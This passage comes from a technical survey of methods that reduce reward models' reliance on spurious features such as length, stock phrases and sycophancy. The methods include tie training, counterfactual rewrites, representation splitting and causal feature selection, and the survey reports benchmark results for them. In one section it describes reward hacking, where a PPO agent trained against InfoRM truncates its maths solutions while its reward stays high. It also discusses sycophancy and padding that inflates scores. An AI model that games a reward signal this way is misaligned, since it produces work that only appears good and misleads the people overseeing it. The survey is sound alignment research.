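where Φ_j is a measured feature, ω_j sets how quickly similarity falls off, and the weights α_j add up to 1. K is near 1 when the two responses have similar features, so the model needs a larger margin on pairs that the shortcuts can't separate. This effect is small. With λ₁ at its maximum of 0.1, it increases a pair's influence on training by at most 11%. The second term directly penalises correlation between the score and each feature, so it probably does more of the work.

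Including helpfulness among these features is hard to justify, because people usually want a helpful answer. If the penalty removed all correlation between score and helpfulness, it would remove much of what the reward model is meant to learn. The penalty's weight is also at most 0.1, which limits the damage.

Ye and colleagues trained a reward model on eight public preference datasets without adding artificial bias. It scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 87.0% for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, its scores were almost uncorrelated with length, tone or sycophancy.

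On RM-Bench, however, style still changed many of the choices made by Ye and colleagues' model. In the benchmark's easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs the wrong one does. The model was right on 90.6% of the easy pairs and 46.9% of the hard ones, nearly the same gap as for a Skywork reward model without their method (89.0% and 46.6%). A correlation computed across a whole benchmark can miss this effect because it mixes responses to different prompts, while each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt.

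### Splitting the representation in two

The remaining methods split the network's representation into a causal part and a spurious part and compute the reward from the causal part alone. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, CARD, which has two stages. CARD still requires engineers to name the spurious feature and supply a measure of it, S.

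In the first stage, an encoder turns each text into two sets of numbers, Z_C and Z_S, and a decoder reconstructs the text from both. Only the distribution of Z_S is allowed to change with S, and an extra penalty discourages statistical dependence between Z_C and S. In the second stage, a small network learns a Bradley–Terry reward from Z_C.

Ng and colleagues prove that this method can recover the right Z_C, up to a reversible transformation, under three assumptions. The model must match the data distribution, the underlying factors must determine the text and be recoverable from it, and S must vary enough to affect every event that involves the spurious factors. Without these assumptions, many ways of dividing the factors into Z_C and Z_S fit the same data. The proof defines Z_C as the largest set of factors that are independent of S. If S is length and thorough answers tend to be long,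 thoroughness depends on S, so it belongs to Z_S and the reward no longer reflects it.

For cases where nobody can name the spurious feature, Ng and colleagues propose using many annotators. If each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the factors, the factors that all annotators use can be identified under further conditions. These shared factors are the causal ones only if every annotator uses every causal factor and no spurious factor is common to all of them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor used by every annotator would look the same as a causal one. For example, if every annotator preferred long answers, length would appear to be causal. Their experiments test only the version of the method that requires a named feature.

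In those experiments, the researchers introduced the spurious correlations and varied their strength at test time. In the sycophancy test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly accompanied preferred responses. In the concept bias test, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives each model's accuracy at the least favourable setting.

| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
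|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| MMD penalty of Wang and colleagues | 54% | 34% |
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was the only trained model to beat random scores on both. Most of its 29-point gain on concept bias came from replacing the ordinary model's text embedding with the new one, since a reward trained on Z_C and Z_S together reached 55%, 24 points above the ordinary model. The split added the other five points and reduced the average bias from 0.42 to 0.15. The MMD penalty helped much less here than in Wang and colleagues' test on shoe reviews, perhaps because the models here use BERT, a much smaller language model.

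Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, does not require naming the spurious feature. It divides the hidden vector into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the hidden vector from both parts, which keeps the model from discarding information altogether, and a penalty limits how much information each part carries. An adversary is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part. Its gradient is reversed when it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to remove from that part whatever the adversary could use.

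None of these terms separates causal features from spurious ones that predict the labels. If redness predicts people's choices, the preference loss trains the causal part to include it, and the adversary trains the non-causal part to exclude it. The limit on information should remove features that don't help predict the labels, but it should keep redness because redness does help.

In reply, Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is identifiable if the data come from sufficiently varied environments that differ only in the spurious features, and if the learned representation is independent of the environment and contains everything needed to predict the reward. But CausalRM's training procedure uses no environment labels, so nothing in it enforces that independence. Yang and colleagues accept that recovering causal mechanisms from preference data alone remains an open problem. They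 also ran an experiment in which they changed only the final answer in maths solutions, from right to wrong. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model. This shows that CausalRM is more sensitive to a causal feature, but it doesn't test whether CausalRM is insensitive to spurious ones.

They tested the latter with length and a stock phrase. For length, they grouped correct maths solutions by length and computed the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for an MMD penalty on length, and 0.12 for ODIN, a method with separate outputs for quality and length. For the phrase, they put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses. In the test, the phrase was equally common in both, so it did not help predict which response was preferred, but it was not systematically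 misleading either. On new pairs from the same dataset, CausalRM was 70.6% accurate, compared with 59.2% for the ordinary model. CausalRM also did better than the MMD penalty, which was 67.1% accurate, even though engineers had specified the phrase only for the MMD penalty.

The theory doesn't explain that success. In training, the phrase strongly predicted the label and took almost no information to represent, so the preference loss and the limit on information should both have led the model to use it. Accuracy dropped to 67.3% without the adversary and to 46.0% without the limits on information, so the limits matter more than the adversary, but it is unclear why they suppress this particular phrase.

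### What happens when an agent optimises the score?

Most of the evidence so far concerns how reward models rank existing responses. Some studies also optimised an agent, but that agent did not always face the bias in question.

| Study | What engineers specify | Bias added artificially | Bias studied without adding it | Agent optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Feature and bins | Phrase, review topic | Length, demographics | PPO, for every bias |
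| Li and colleagues | Label for each pair | Phrase, format | Length | PPO and DPO, for length |
| Ye and colleagues | List of measured features | None | Length, tone, sycophancy | Best of 8 responses, and DPO |
| Ng and colleagues | Measure of the feature | Phrase, review topic | None | Results are for rankings |
| Yang and colleagues | Nothing | Phrase | Length | PPO, without the phrase |

Ye and colleagues found that their reward model led to higher win rates than the alternatives, with responses of moderate length, both when it chose the best of eight responses and after DPO. Choosing the best of eight puts little optimization pressure on a reward model, because the policy doesn't change.

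Li and colleagues also tested DIR under stronger optimization, using its rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with PPO. The chatbot's average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, compared with 63.3% when it was trained with Skywork's public reward model. One trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, accounts for 2.6 of the 3.4 points gained. On a separate test of open-ended questions, responses became about 10% shorter (679 tokens instead of 754), and a language-model judge preferred them to the original model's 54.3% of the time. These results suggest that reducing the reliance on length did not harm the chatbot, but they don't isolate the effect of the penalty because the reward models' training also differed in other ways.

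Held-out accuracy again did little to predict a failure in Yang and colleagues' maths experiment. They trained the same language model with PPO against each of four reward models and measured how often it gave the correct final answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Correct answers after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
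| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than two points behind the ordinary reward model on held-out pairs, but the agent trained on it with PPO did far worse than before training, when it answered 66.9% of problems correctly. The agent often broke off its solutions or left out the box for the final answer, while its predicted reward stayed high. When Yang and colleagues changed a correct final answer to a wrong one, InfoRM's score fell in only 29.1% of cases. Its compression had apparently removed much of the information about the feature that mattered most, whether the final answer was correct, so the agent had little to gain from giving an answer at all.

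## Can ties and counterfactual pairs weaken spurious features that nobody has named?

Instead of adding the previous section's penalties to the loss, engineers can change the training pairs. Suppose a reward model has learned to favour red boxes. The engineers take two boxes of the same size, one red and one blue, and add the pair to the training data twice, once with each box as the winner. No scoring rule can satisfy both labels, so the best compromise is to score the boxes equally. Moya and colleagues call this tie training. The engineers need to know that the boxes are equally good, but they don't need to know that colour was the problem.

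### How a tie removes weight

Let m be the red box's lead over the blue one in the model's score. The Bradley–Terry loss on the two copies, and its slope, are

$$\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})+\log(1+e^{m}),\qquad \ell'(m)=\sigma(m)-\sigma(-m)=\tanh(m/2).$$

At m = 2, the copy in which red wins pushes the lead up with a strength of 0.12, and the copy in which blue wins pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. The second push is stronger because the loss has a larger gradient when the model gives the label a lower probability. The lead therefore shrinks until it reaches zero, where the pushes balance. Choosing one label at random for each tie has the same effect on average.

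In a linear model, the lead is m = w_cΔx_c + w_sΔx_s, where Δx is the difference between the boxes in each feature. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is tanh(m/2) times the difference in that feature. The boxes are the same size, so the tie doesn't change the weight on size. But a single tie only requires the weighted differences to add up to zero. If the red box is also less shiny, the model can offset a wrong weight on redness with a wrong weight on shininess. Removing both wrong weights takes ties whose differences in redness and shininess are in different proportions.

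In the earlier two-feature example, winners led by 0.5 on average in both size and redness, and the linearised solution gave each feature a weight of 0.56/β. If 30% of the pairs are ties that differ in redness about as much as ordinary pairs do, the weight on redness falls to 0.25/β and the weight on size rises to 0.80/β. If the ties differ twice as much in redness, the weights are 0.10/β for redness and 0.92/β for size. Size gains weight because it now accounts for preferences that redness used to explain.

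With DPO, a lead of zero means the policy keeps the reference model's relative odds for the two responses. Ties can therefore stop DPO from adding a preference for a spurious feature, but they don't remove one that the reference model already had. A separate reward model has no reference model, so a lead of zero means the two responses get equal scores.

Developers often discard near-ties, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for this practice. The researchers added pairs of similar translations to DPO data and always labelled the translation that an automatic metric scored slightly higher as the winner. The policy stayed closer to the reference model, but at nearly every distance from it, translation quality was lower than without the added pairs. Two DPO variants that assign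 an explicit probability to a tie avoided this loss. The labels were not balanced and half of the pairs were ties, so the result doesn't show that a smaller share of balanced ties would reduce quality too.

### Choosing a hotel

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used DPO to train it on 5,000 synthetic choices between pairs of hotels. A hotel's value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other fields, such as street number, lobby size and number of employees, did not affect value but correlated almost perfectly with it in the training data.

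The researchers made ties from hotels of nearly equal value and labelled them at random. In an informative tie, one hotel had the most desirable values in all seven spurious fields and the other had the least desirable. In an uninformative tie, the fields followed value as usual, so they differed little between the two hotels. The table shows accuracy on test data that kept, removed or reversed the correlation between these fields and value.

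| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The uninformative ties are the closest test of whether the method works on features that nobody has named, because making them requires knowing only the hotels' value. On the reversed test, they closed more than half of the accuracy gap between using no ties and using informative ties. Accuracy on that test was 82% when a tenth of the ties were informative. In a separate experiment with five runs per setting, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64% without ties to about 76% when ties made up 10% of the data, and to 86% when they made up 50%.

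With informative ties, accuracy was lower when the correlation was removed than when it was reversed. This is hard to explain, because a model with some remaining preference for large lobbies should do worst on the reversed test.

Moya and colleagues also added ties to the neural-network experiment in which accuracy on reversed correlations had stayed near 25% however much data they used. With 25% ties and a large dataset, that accuracy rose to about 70%. The network still relied heavily on spurious features. The gap in accuracy between pairs where those features agreed with quality and pairs where they opposed it fell from about 70 points to 45. The researchers had made these ties by reversing every spurious feature before mixing the features together, which an engineer who hadn't identified those features could not do.

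### Which ties to use

A tie has no effect when the model already gives equal scores, since tanh(0) is zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on ordinary pairs, measure its margin on every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. Under a Gaussian model of how the ties differ, they prove that this rule gives the largest expected initial reduction in reliance among rules that use only the margins.

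They tested the rule on a new version of the hotel task and on a second task, where the safe answer always wins and usually contains more copies of one emoji. A tie in the second task pairs a safe answer with the same text without the emojis. The table gives accuracy when the correlations are reversed, after training with 500 ties from a pool of 2,000.

| Task and model | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
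|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Llama 1B | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis, Llama 1B | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Hotels, Qwen3 4B | 27.2% | 62.6% |
| Emojis, Qwen3 4B | 63.4% | 71.1% |

Accuracy on reversed correlations can rise for the wrong reason, because a model that had learned to prefer hotels with small lobbies would also do well. The researchers therefore ran a test in which the hotel fields carried no information. On that test, selecting ties instead of using random ones raised the Llama model's accuracy from 85.7% to 92.9%. A rule that needs more computation, because it uses gradients to estimate each tie's effect, did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis for the Llama model. Although ties brought an improvement on the emoji task, using all 2,000 lowered accuracy on the original correlation from 96.1% to 92.6%.

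Adding ties after a model had finished training worked less well than including them from the start. On hotels, continued training with all 2,000 ties raised the model's accuracy to 86.9% when the fields carried no information. But its average squared margin on held-out ties also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8, while a model trained from scratch on the same data averaged 0.48. Better accuracy on shifted data is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using a feature.

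Choosing ties by margin also has a risk that these experiments could not reveal, because the ties in the hotel and emoji tasks were equal by construction. If a pool contains pairs that someone has wrongly labeled as equal, a good reward model will give many of them large margins because one response is better. The rule would then select these mislabeled pairs and train the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

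### Who certifies that two responses are equal?

With natural responses, a person or a language model has to judge equality, and that judge may share the bias. Suppose the judge scores a response as q + bs, where q is its true quality, s is a spurious feature and b is the judge's bias. Two responses tie in the judge's view when Δq = −bΔs. A reward model with weights w_q and w_s scores them equally when

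$$w_q\Delta q+w_s\Delta s=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_s=b\,w_q.$$

Ties from this judge therefore pull the reward model's bias towards the judge's instead of towards zero. If the reward model adds 0.4 points for 100 empty words, the ties help when the judge adds 0.2 but make the model worse when the judge adds 0.6. One practical option is to have a slower, more careful judge certify a small number of ties. General-purpose language models may be poor judges of sycophancy, because those tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the flattering answer far more often than people did.

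Random errors do less harm than shared bias. They add some pairs that differ in quality but have random labels, which weakens the weights on causal features as well as spurious ones. In a linear simulation, Moya and colleagues let the causal features vary slightly within ties, with a variance of 0.1, compared with 5 for the spurious features. The spurious weights still shrank sharply, and the causal weights moved closer to their correct values.

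The pull towards equal scores comes from the loss, so it should also occur in larger models. How much it helps depends on how equal natural ties are and how much their spurious features vary, and experiments on synthetic hotels can't establish either. The language-model tests used models with one and four billion parameters, with only a single run for the larger one. Without ties, the larger model relied more on the hotel fields, scoring 12.7% on reversed correlations compared with 30.5% for the smaller one, so size alone did not solve the problem. No agent was optimised against a reward model trained with ties in either set of language-model experiments.

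### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

Some preference datasets already contain many ties that are labeled as if one answer were better. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found this when teaching language models new facts. They first trained a model on texts containing the facts, then applied DPO with a reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. A judge model rated about two thirds of the losing answers in one dataset as factually correct, so DPO was making correct answers less likely because of their style.

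Their method, SD-DPO, keeps a pair's label when the losing answer is wrong and reverses it when the losing answer is right. If p is the share of pairs with a wrong losing answer, each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). For example, if 100 of 300 pairs have a wrong losing answer, the weight is 0.5. The 100 pairs that keep their labels push the model towards the winners' style, and the 200 reversed pairs each push against it with half the strength. The two effects cancel, without anyone having to identify how the styles differ.

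On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test that the model had to answer from memory, accuracy was 56.2% before this stage. The best DPO configuration reached 56.5%, a variant that corrects only for length reached 57.3%, and SD-DPO reached 59.2%. Three runs of SD-DPO averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. Removing only the reversal from SD-DPO lowered accuracy to 55.8%. These figures come from each method's best checkpoint, which inflates all of them. On AToKE, a test of facts that change over time, accuracy was 88.5% beforehand, 73.8% after DPO and 98.2% after SD-DPO, in a single run judged by a language model.

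The cancellation assumes that the difference in style is the same in every pair. That is more plausible when one template produced all the winners and one model produced all the losers than when many people and models wrote the responses. The cancellation also holds only at the start of training. As the model learns the facts, the ordinary pairs push less while the reversed ones continue to push. In a simplified model with a factual margin m_f and a shared style margin m_s, the two kinds of pairs balance at m_s = −m_f/2, where the reward model prefers the losers' style. Balanced labels on the style-only pairs would instead keep pulling the style margin towards zero. Yamamoto and Kawahara limit the problem by using a small training budget. Their method also adds weights and a term that protects correct answers, so it changes the loss as well as the pairs.

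### Rewriting one attribute at a time

RRM, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, creates ties without having to judge the quality of answers. For each prompt, it takes two answers to other prompts and treats them as equally good, since neither is relevant. Moya and colleagues note that their own theory does not cover such ties, because the two answers usually differ in causal features too. The ties therefore also affect weights that the model needs.

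Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine ties of this kind with counterfactual pairs. Their method, Crome, starts from ordinary preference data:

1. A language model lists attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites a weaker answer to improve one attribute, or a stronger answer to worsen one, and the better version becomes the winner.
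3. The engineers attach original and rewritten pairs to unrelated questions and label them as ties.
4. They keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with little confidence.

The ties compensate for side effects of the rewriting. Making an answer clearer often makes it longer, so the pairs from step 2 could teach the model to reward length. As answers to an unrelated question, both versions are equally useless and should score the same despite their different lengths.

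However, a network could satisfy these ties and still rely on length. It could give both answers the same low score because neither fits the question, yet score longer answers higher when the answers do fit. Srivastava and colleagues found that adding ties improved results on both of their main benchmarks, so the training probably carries over to relevant answers to some extent. Their supporting theorem doesn't settle whether it does, because it assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one.

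The table shows their results for a nine-billion-parameter reward model when Gemma 3, an open-weight language model, wrote the counterfactuals. The last column shows the proportional drop in accuracy from RewardBench to its reworded version, reWordBench.

| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 25.6% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 21.6% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 20.3% |

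Crome was more accurate than RRM on the reworded pairs mainly because it was already more accurate before the rewording. When the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the counterfactuals, Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench. Its largest gain over RRM was on safety questions, where it scored 87.1% and RRM scored 74.7%. This suggests that more of the benefit came from teaching the model to notice causal attributes than from teaching it to ignore spurious ones.

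Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of several responses, and GPT-4 compared the models' choices. With four responses to choose from, Crome's choice beat RRM's in 28% of cases and lost in 14%. With 32 responses, it won 45% and lost 22%. Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner in both cases, so its advantage stayed about the same under stronger selection.

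Rewrites can change more than intended. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase meant to alter only style may also alter the content, and labelling the pair a tie then teaches the model to ignore a real difference. A rewriting model also leaves traces of its own phrasing, which the reward model could learn to reward if rewrites always won. Crome's rewrites win when they improve an answer and lose when they worsen one, so if the two kinds are equally common, the traces lose most of their value for predicting which answer wins.

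Rewrites can also target known biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues do this partly because untargeted counterfactuals sometimes vary too little to help. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning on targeted rewrites with RRM-style training on five existing reward models. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 54.5% with targeted rewrites and to 56.8% with RRM-style training. Targeted rewrites made one of the five models slightly worse. The BiasReducer method, which edits only the final linear layer to reduce its dependence on attributes chosen in advance, reached 60.8%. Liu and colleagues ran the other two methods themselves, so another team might rank the three differently.

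## Can a learner find out from data which inputs are causal?

Engineers can also limit a reward model's inputs through causal feature selection, which keeps only the inputs that determine how good the behaviour is. Ordinary feature selection keeps the inputs that best predict people's judgements, which can include spurious ones.

Suppose people rate boxes, and a box's rating is its size plus other merits that the robot can't sense, such as sturdiness. Warehouse staff then paint each box, using more red for higher ratings. Size therefore affects the rating, which affects redness. Size and the unseen merits are independent, each with variance 1, and redness equals the rating plus noise with variance 0.25. The table gives the squared error of the best linear prediction of the rating, first on boxes painted this way and then after someone repaints them at random with the same range of reds.

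| Inputs kept | Error with the staff's paint | Error after random repainting |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redness | 0.22 | 3.78 |
| Both | 0.20 | 3.08 |

Ordinary selection picks redness when it is allowed one input, and still includes redness when it is allowed two. After repainting, both choices do worse than giving every box the same score, which has an error of 2. The causal choice is size alone, but on any held-out test with the staff's paint, its error is five times that of using both inputs. A robot that chooses inputs by their held-out loss, as Bobu and colleagues' robot does, would therefore reject the causal choice.

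### What passive data can't settle

Only comparisons in which two inputs favour different answers can show which input matters. If the differences in size and redness between paired boxes are Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ, they have opposite signs in a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of pairs. That is 14% of pairs at ρ = 0.9, 4.5% at ρ = 0.99 and none at ρ = 1.

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer causes from passive data by testing which variables remain related once others are known. They usually assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the causal structure requires it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, show that this assumption fails in MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car must get out of a valley. Two inputs influenced the expert's next action, and a third, the expert's previous action, did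 not. Separately, the three inputs carried 0.38, 0.71 and 0.65 bits of information about the next action, but only 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits once the previous state and action were known. A discovery algorithm would therefore classify none of them as a cause. The two real causes look irrelevant because the previous state and action already determine them.

Redundant inputs to a reward model cause the same problem. Given the joint angles, the gripper's position adds no information about which trajectory people prefer, even if they judge by position.

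Choosing inputs would be a routine calculation if engineers knew the causal structure. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) reduces a version of this choice to a standard network-flow problem, in which measuring a cause can substitute for measuring its effects, but it assumes that experts or some automated method can supply the causal links.

An intervention sets an input to a chosen value instead of waiting for it to vary. For example, an engineer could paint a large box blue and a small one red, then ask which is better. Suppose "prefer large" and "prefer red" are equally likely explanations, and each assigns 95% probability to the answer it predicts. One answer then provides about 0.7 bits of information, and two answers that agree make one explanation about 400 times as likely as the other.

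### One policy for every subset of inputs

De Haan and colleagues developed their method for behaviour cloning, which copies an expert's actions. They illustrate the problem with a driver who brakes for a pedestrian in a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on during braking. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which fits the demonstrations but fails when the network drives. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to use the pedestrian instead.

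De Haan and colleagues found that extra inputs could make policies worse. They added the previous action to the inputs in MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. Policies with this input either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or failed completely, even though their error on held-out demonstrations was near zero. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the held-out loss and the score in play. They also cite a similar result from a driving simulator, where a network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far.

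Their remedy has two stages. First, they train a single network under random masks. A mask G is a list of n ones and zeros marking which inputs the policy may use, and the policy is

$$\pi_G(X)=f\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big),$$

where ⊙ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask. The network also receives the mask, so it can learn a different policy for each of the 2ⁿ subsets.

The second stage looks for the right mask, in one of two ways:

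- **Trial runs.** The agent runs the policy for one mask and records the total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each input raises or lowers that total, and later trials favour masks with higher predicted totals.
- **Expert queries.** The researchers find states where the masked policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and favour masks whose policies match the answers.

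In MountainCar and the hopping task, both versions identified the true causes. Trial runs took tens of episodes, while DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about states the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in the hopping task for similar rewards. Trial runs also improved the policies in all three Atari games, but expert queries did not work there. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

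Trial runs are hard to use in reward learning because scoring them requires the true total reward, which the reward model is supposed to supply, so a person would have to judge every run. Expert queries are easier to adapt. Engineers could train a reward model with random subsets of its inputs masked, then ask people to compare trajectories that the masked versions rank differently.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticises the method for training on exponentially many causal structures, requiring online interaction, and having been tested in simple environments with a nuisance added by hand. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both expert queries and reward functions by intervening on the state in which each episode starts. They prove, under certain assumptions,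 that their algorithm never masks an input that influences the expert. It may leave some nuisance inputs unmasked. They tested it by selecting inputs for policies on Reacher and a pole-balancing task.

### Choosing comparisons that separate explanations

Chen and colleagues tested active selection on reward models in 2024. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six grid-world tasks with planted spurious features. Three tasks include the glass of water whose surface is still when the agent stops. In the other three, the goal's position or colour follows a pattern in 90% of training environments and varies freely in testing.

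Their method, IMPEC, begins with randomly chosen comparisons and a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw ten networks from the distribution and work out where each would place every candidate trajectory in a ranked list.
2. Pick the trajectory whose true rank should most reduce the uncertainty about the weights.
3. Ask the annotator to compare it with trajectories on the list until its place is known.
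4. Infer its preference labels against everything else on the list.

If some networks reward still water and others reward reaching the goal, they disagree about a trajectory that stops halfway, so step 2 favours that trajectory. Step 4 gets more labels from each answer, because placing a trajectory in a list of 30 takes about five comparisons and can produce 30 labels.

The table shows the true return of agents trained on the learned rewards, averaged over five runs. On each task, every method received the same number of answers from a simulated annotator, either 300 or 600. The p-values are for IMPEC against random comparisons.

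| Task | Random comparisons | Information gain on single pairs | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and random comparisons failed six times (p = 0.08). Choosing single pairs by information gain, without the ranked list, also failed six times.

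Random comparisons needed ten times IMPEC's initial data to produce results as consistent as IMPEC's. But IMPEC used 150 answers for sorting in addition to its 150 initial pairs, so it needed one-fifth as many human answers overall (300 versus 1,500).

Active selection has two requirements that may explain why information gain did so little by itself. First, the pool must contain a trajectory that distinguishes between the possible explanations, but these pools were mostly successful runs, with at most 10% low-return trajectories. Second, the sampled networks must make different predictions. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with digits and vehicles, ensembles didn't stop networks from relying on the digits alone. If every sampled reward model relies on still water, their predictions won't differ enough to single out the trajectory that would expose the mistake. Random masks could help by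 forcing some versions of the model to make predictions without the shortcut.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that IMPEC may also be sensitive to annotator error, since one wrong answer can misplace a trajectory and produce many wrong labels.

### Changing the scene

When the existing trajectories can't separate two explanations, engineers can create new situations. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The system samples several sets of weights that fit the answers so far, finds the best trajectory under each, and selects the pair whose comparison should be most informative. An outer search changes the simulated environment, for example by moving objects on a table or turning grass into gravel, to make that comparison more informative.

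In the example of the red and blue boxes, the outer search would favour a scene with the colours swapped, where a reward for size and a reward for redness are highest for different boxes.

With simulated users, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.998 in a lunar landing task, 0.979 in a tabletop task and 0.906 in a delivery task. Tung and colleagues also asked 25 people six questions per task. The table gives the median correlation between the learned reward and the reward described in the instructions.

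| How the system chose questions | Tabletop | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best policy, in one environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's advantage over random environments on the tabletop task was not statistically significant. With simulated users, random trajectories in random environments matched or beat CRED on the delivery task. Much of the benefit may therefore come from varying the scene in any way. The experiments measured how accurately the system learned trade-offs between listed features, but did not test whether it would reject a planted spurious feature.

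Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that asks about features a person's demonstrations neglected. Before asking, the robot sorts its features into three groups. It keeps its weight estimates for features the demonstrations covered well, discards them for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. In simulation, this improved the reward of the selected trajectories by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning.

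A language model classifies features as relevant or irrelevant using a description of the task, so the method largely determines which inputs are distractors before the questions begin. If the robot wrongly labels a well-covered feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and starts from a worse position. A study with 12 people also found a clear benefit, but the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping.

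Merker and colleagues also tried telling people to consider only the neglected features when answering. This improved the learned reward in the user study, but in simulation, adding the instruction to standard active learning eventually made the reward worse. Answers about the neglected features contain no direct information about distractors, so they did not correct the spurious weights learned from the demonstrations.

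### Subtracting a known nuisance

If engineers can name and measure a nuisance variable, they can try to remove its influence statistically. Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed a general method for this in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). Let Y be a rating, D the feature whose effect τ the engineers want to know, and X the variables to adjust for:

$$Y=\tau D+g(X)+\varepsilon,\qquad D=m(X)+V.$$

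The functions g and m may be complicated, so engineers train one model to predict Y from X and another to predict D from X, then subtract the predictions from the actual values. Regressing what is left of Y on what is left of D gives an estimate of τ. This procedure, called partialling out, uses only the variation in D and Y that X can't predict on average, as *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) explains. Engineers fit the two models on different examples from those used to estimate τ, so that overfitting doesn't distort the result.

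Double machine learning tolerates imperfect models because its bias depends on the product of their errors. If each model is off by about 10%, the bias is on the order of 1%. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrates this in an example where the true effect is 0.5. Ordinary regression had a bias of about 0.31 at every sample size, while double machine learning had a bias below 0.002.

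Fokoué also simulates length bias. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of a response's content and its length. People's preferences depend only on content, but the reward model receives a noisy measure of content and the exact length. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, so padding raises the score. Fokoué reports a length weight of about zero after partialling length out of both the content measure and the preferences.

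Partialling out length produces a weight for content, and the final step then leaves length out of the reward, so the zero weight on length is not a finding from the data. In a linear model with plenty of data, partialling out gives the same weights as ordinary regression on both inputs. For example, if ordinary regression gives content a weight of 1.2 and length 0.4, partialling out length also gives content 1.2. Partialling out content to test whether length matters gives length 0.4, because the noisy measure of content doesn't capture all of its quality. The method assumes that X includes everything that affects both the feature and the rating, and here it doesn't.

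The simulation therefore shows that padding can't raise a reward that doesn't depend on length. It assumes that engineers know length is the spurious feature, that length has no value of its own, and that content is given as a separate number.

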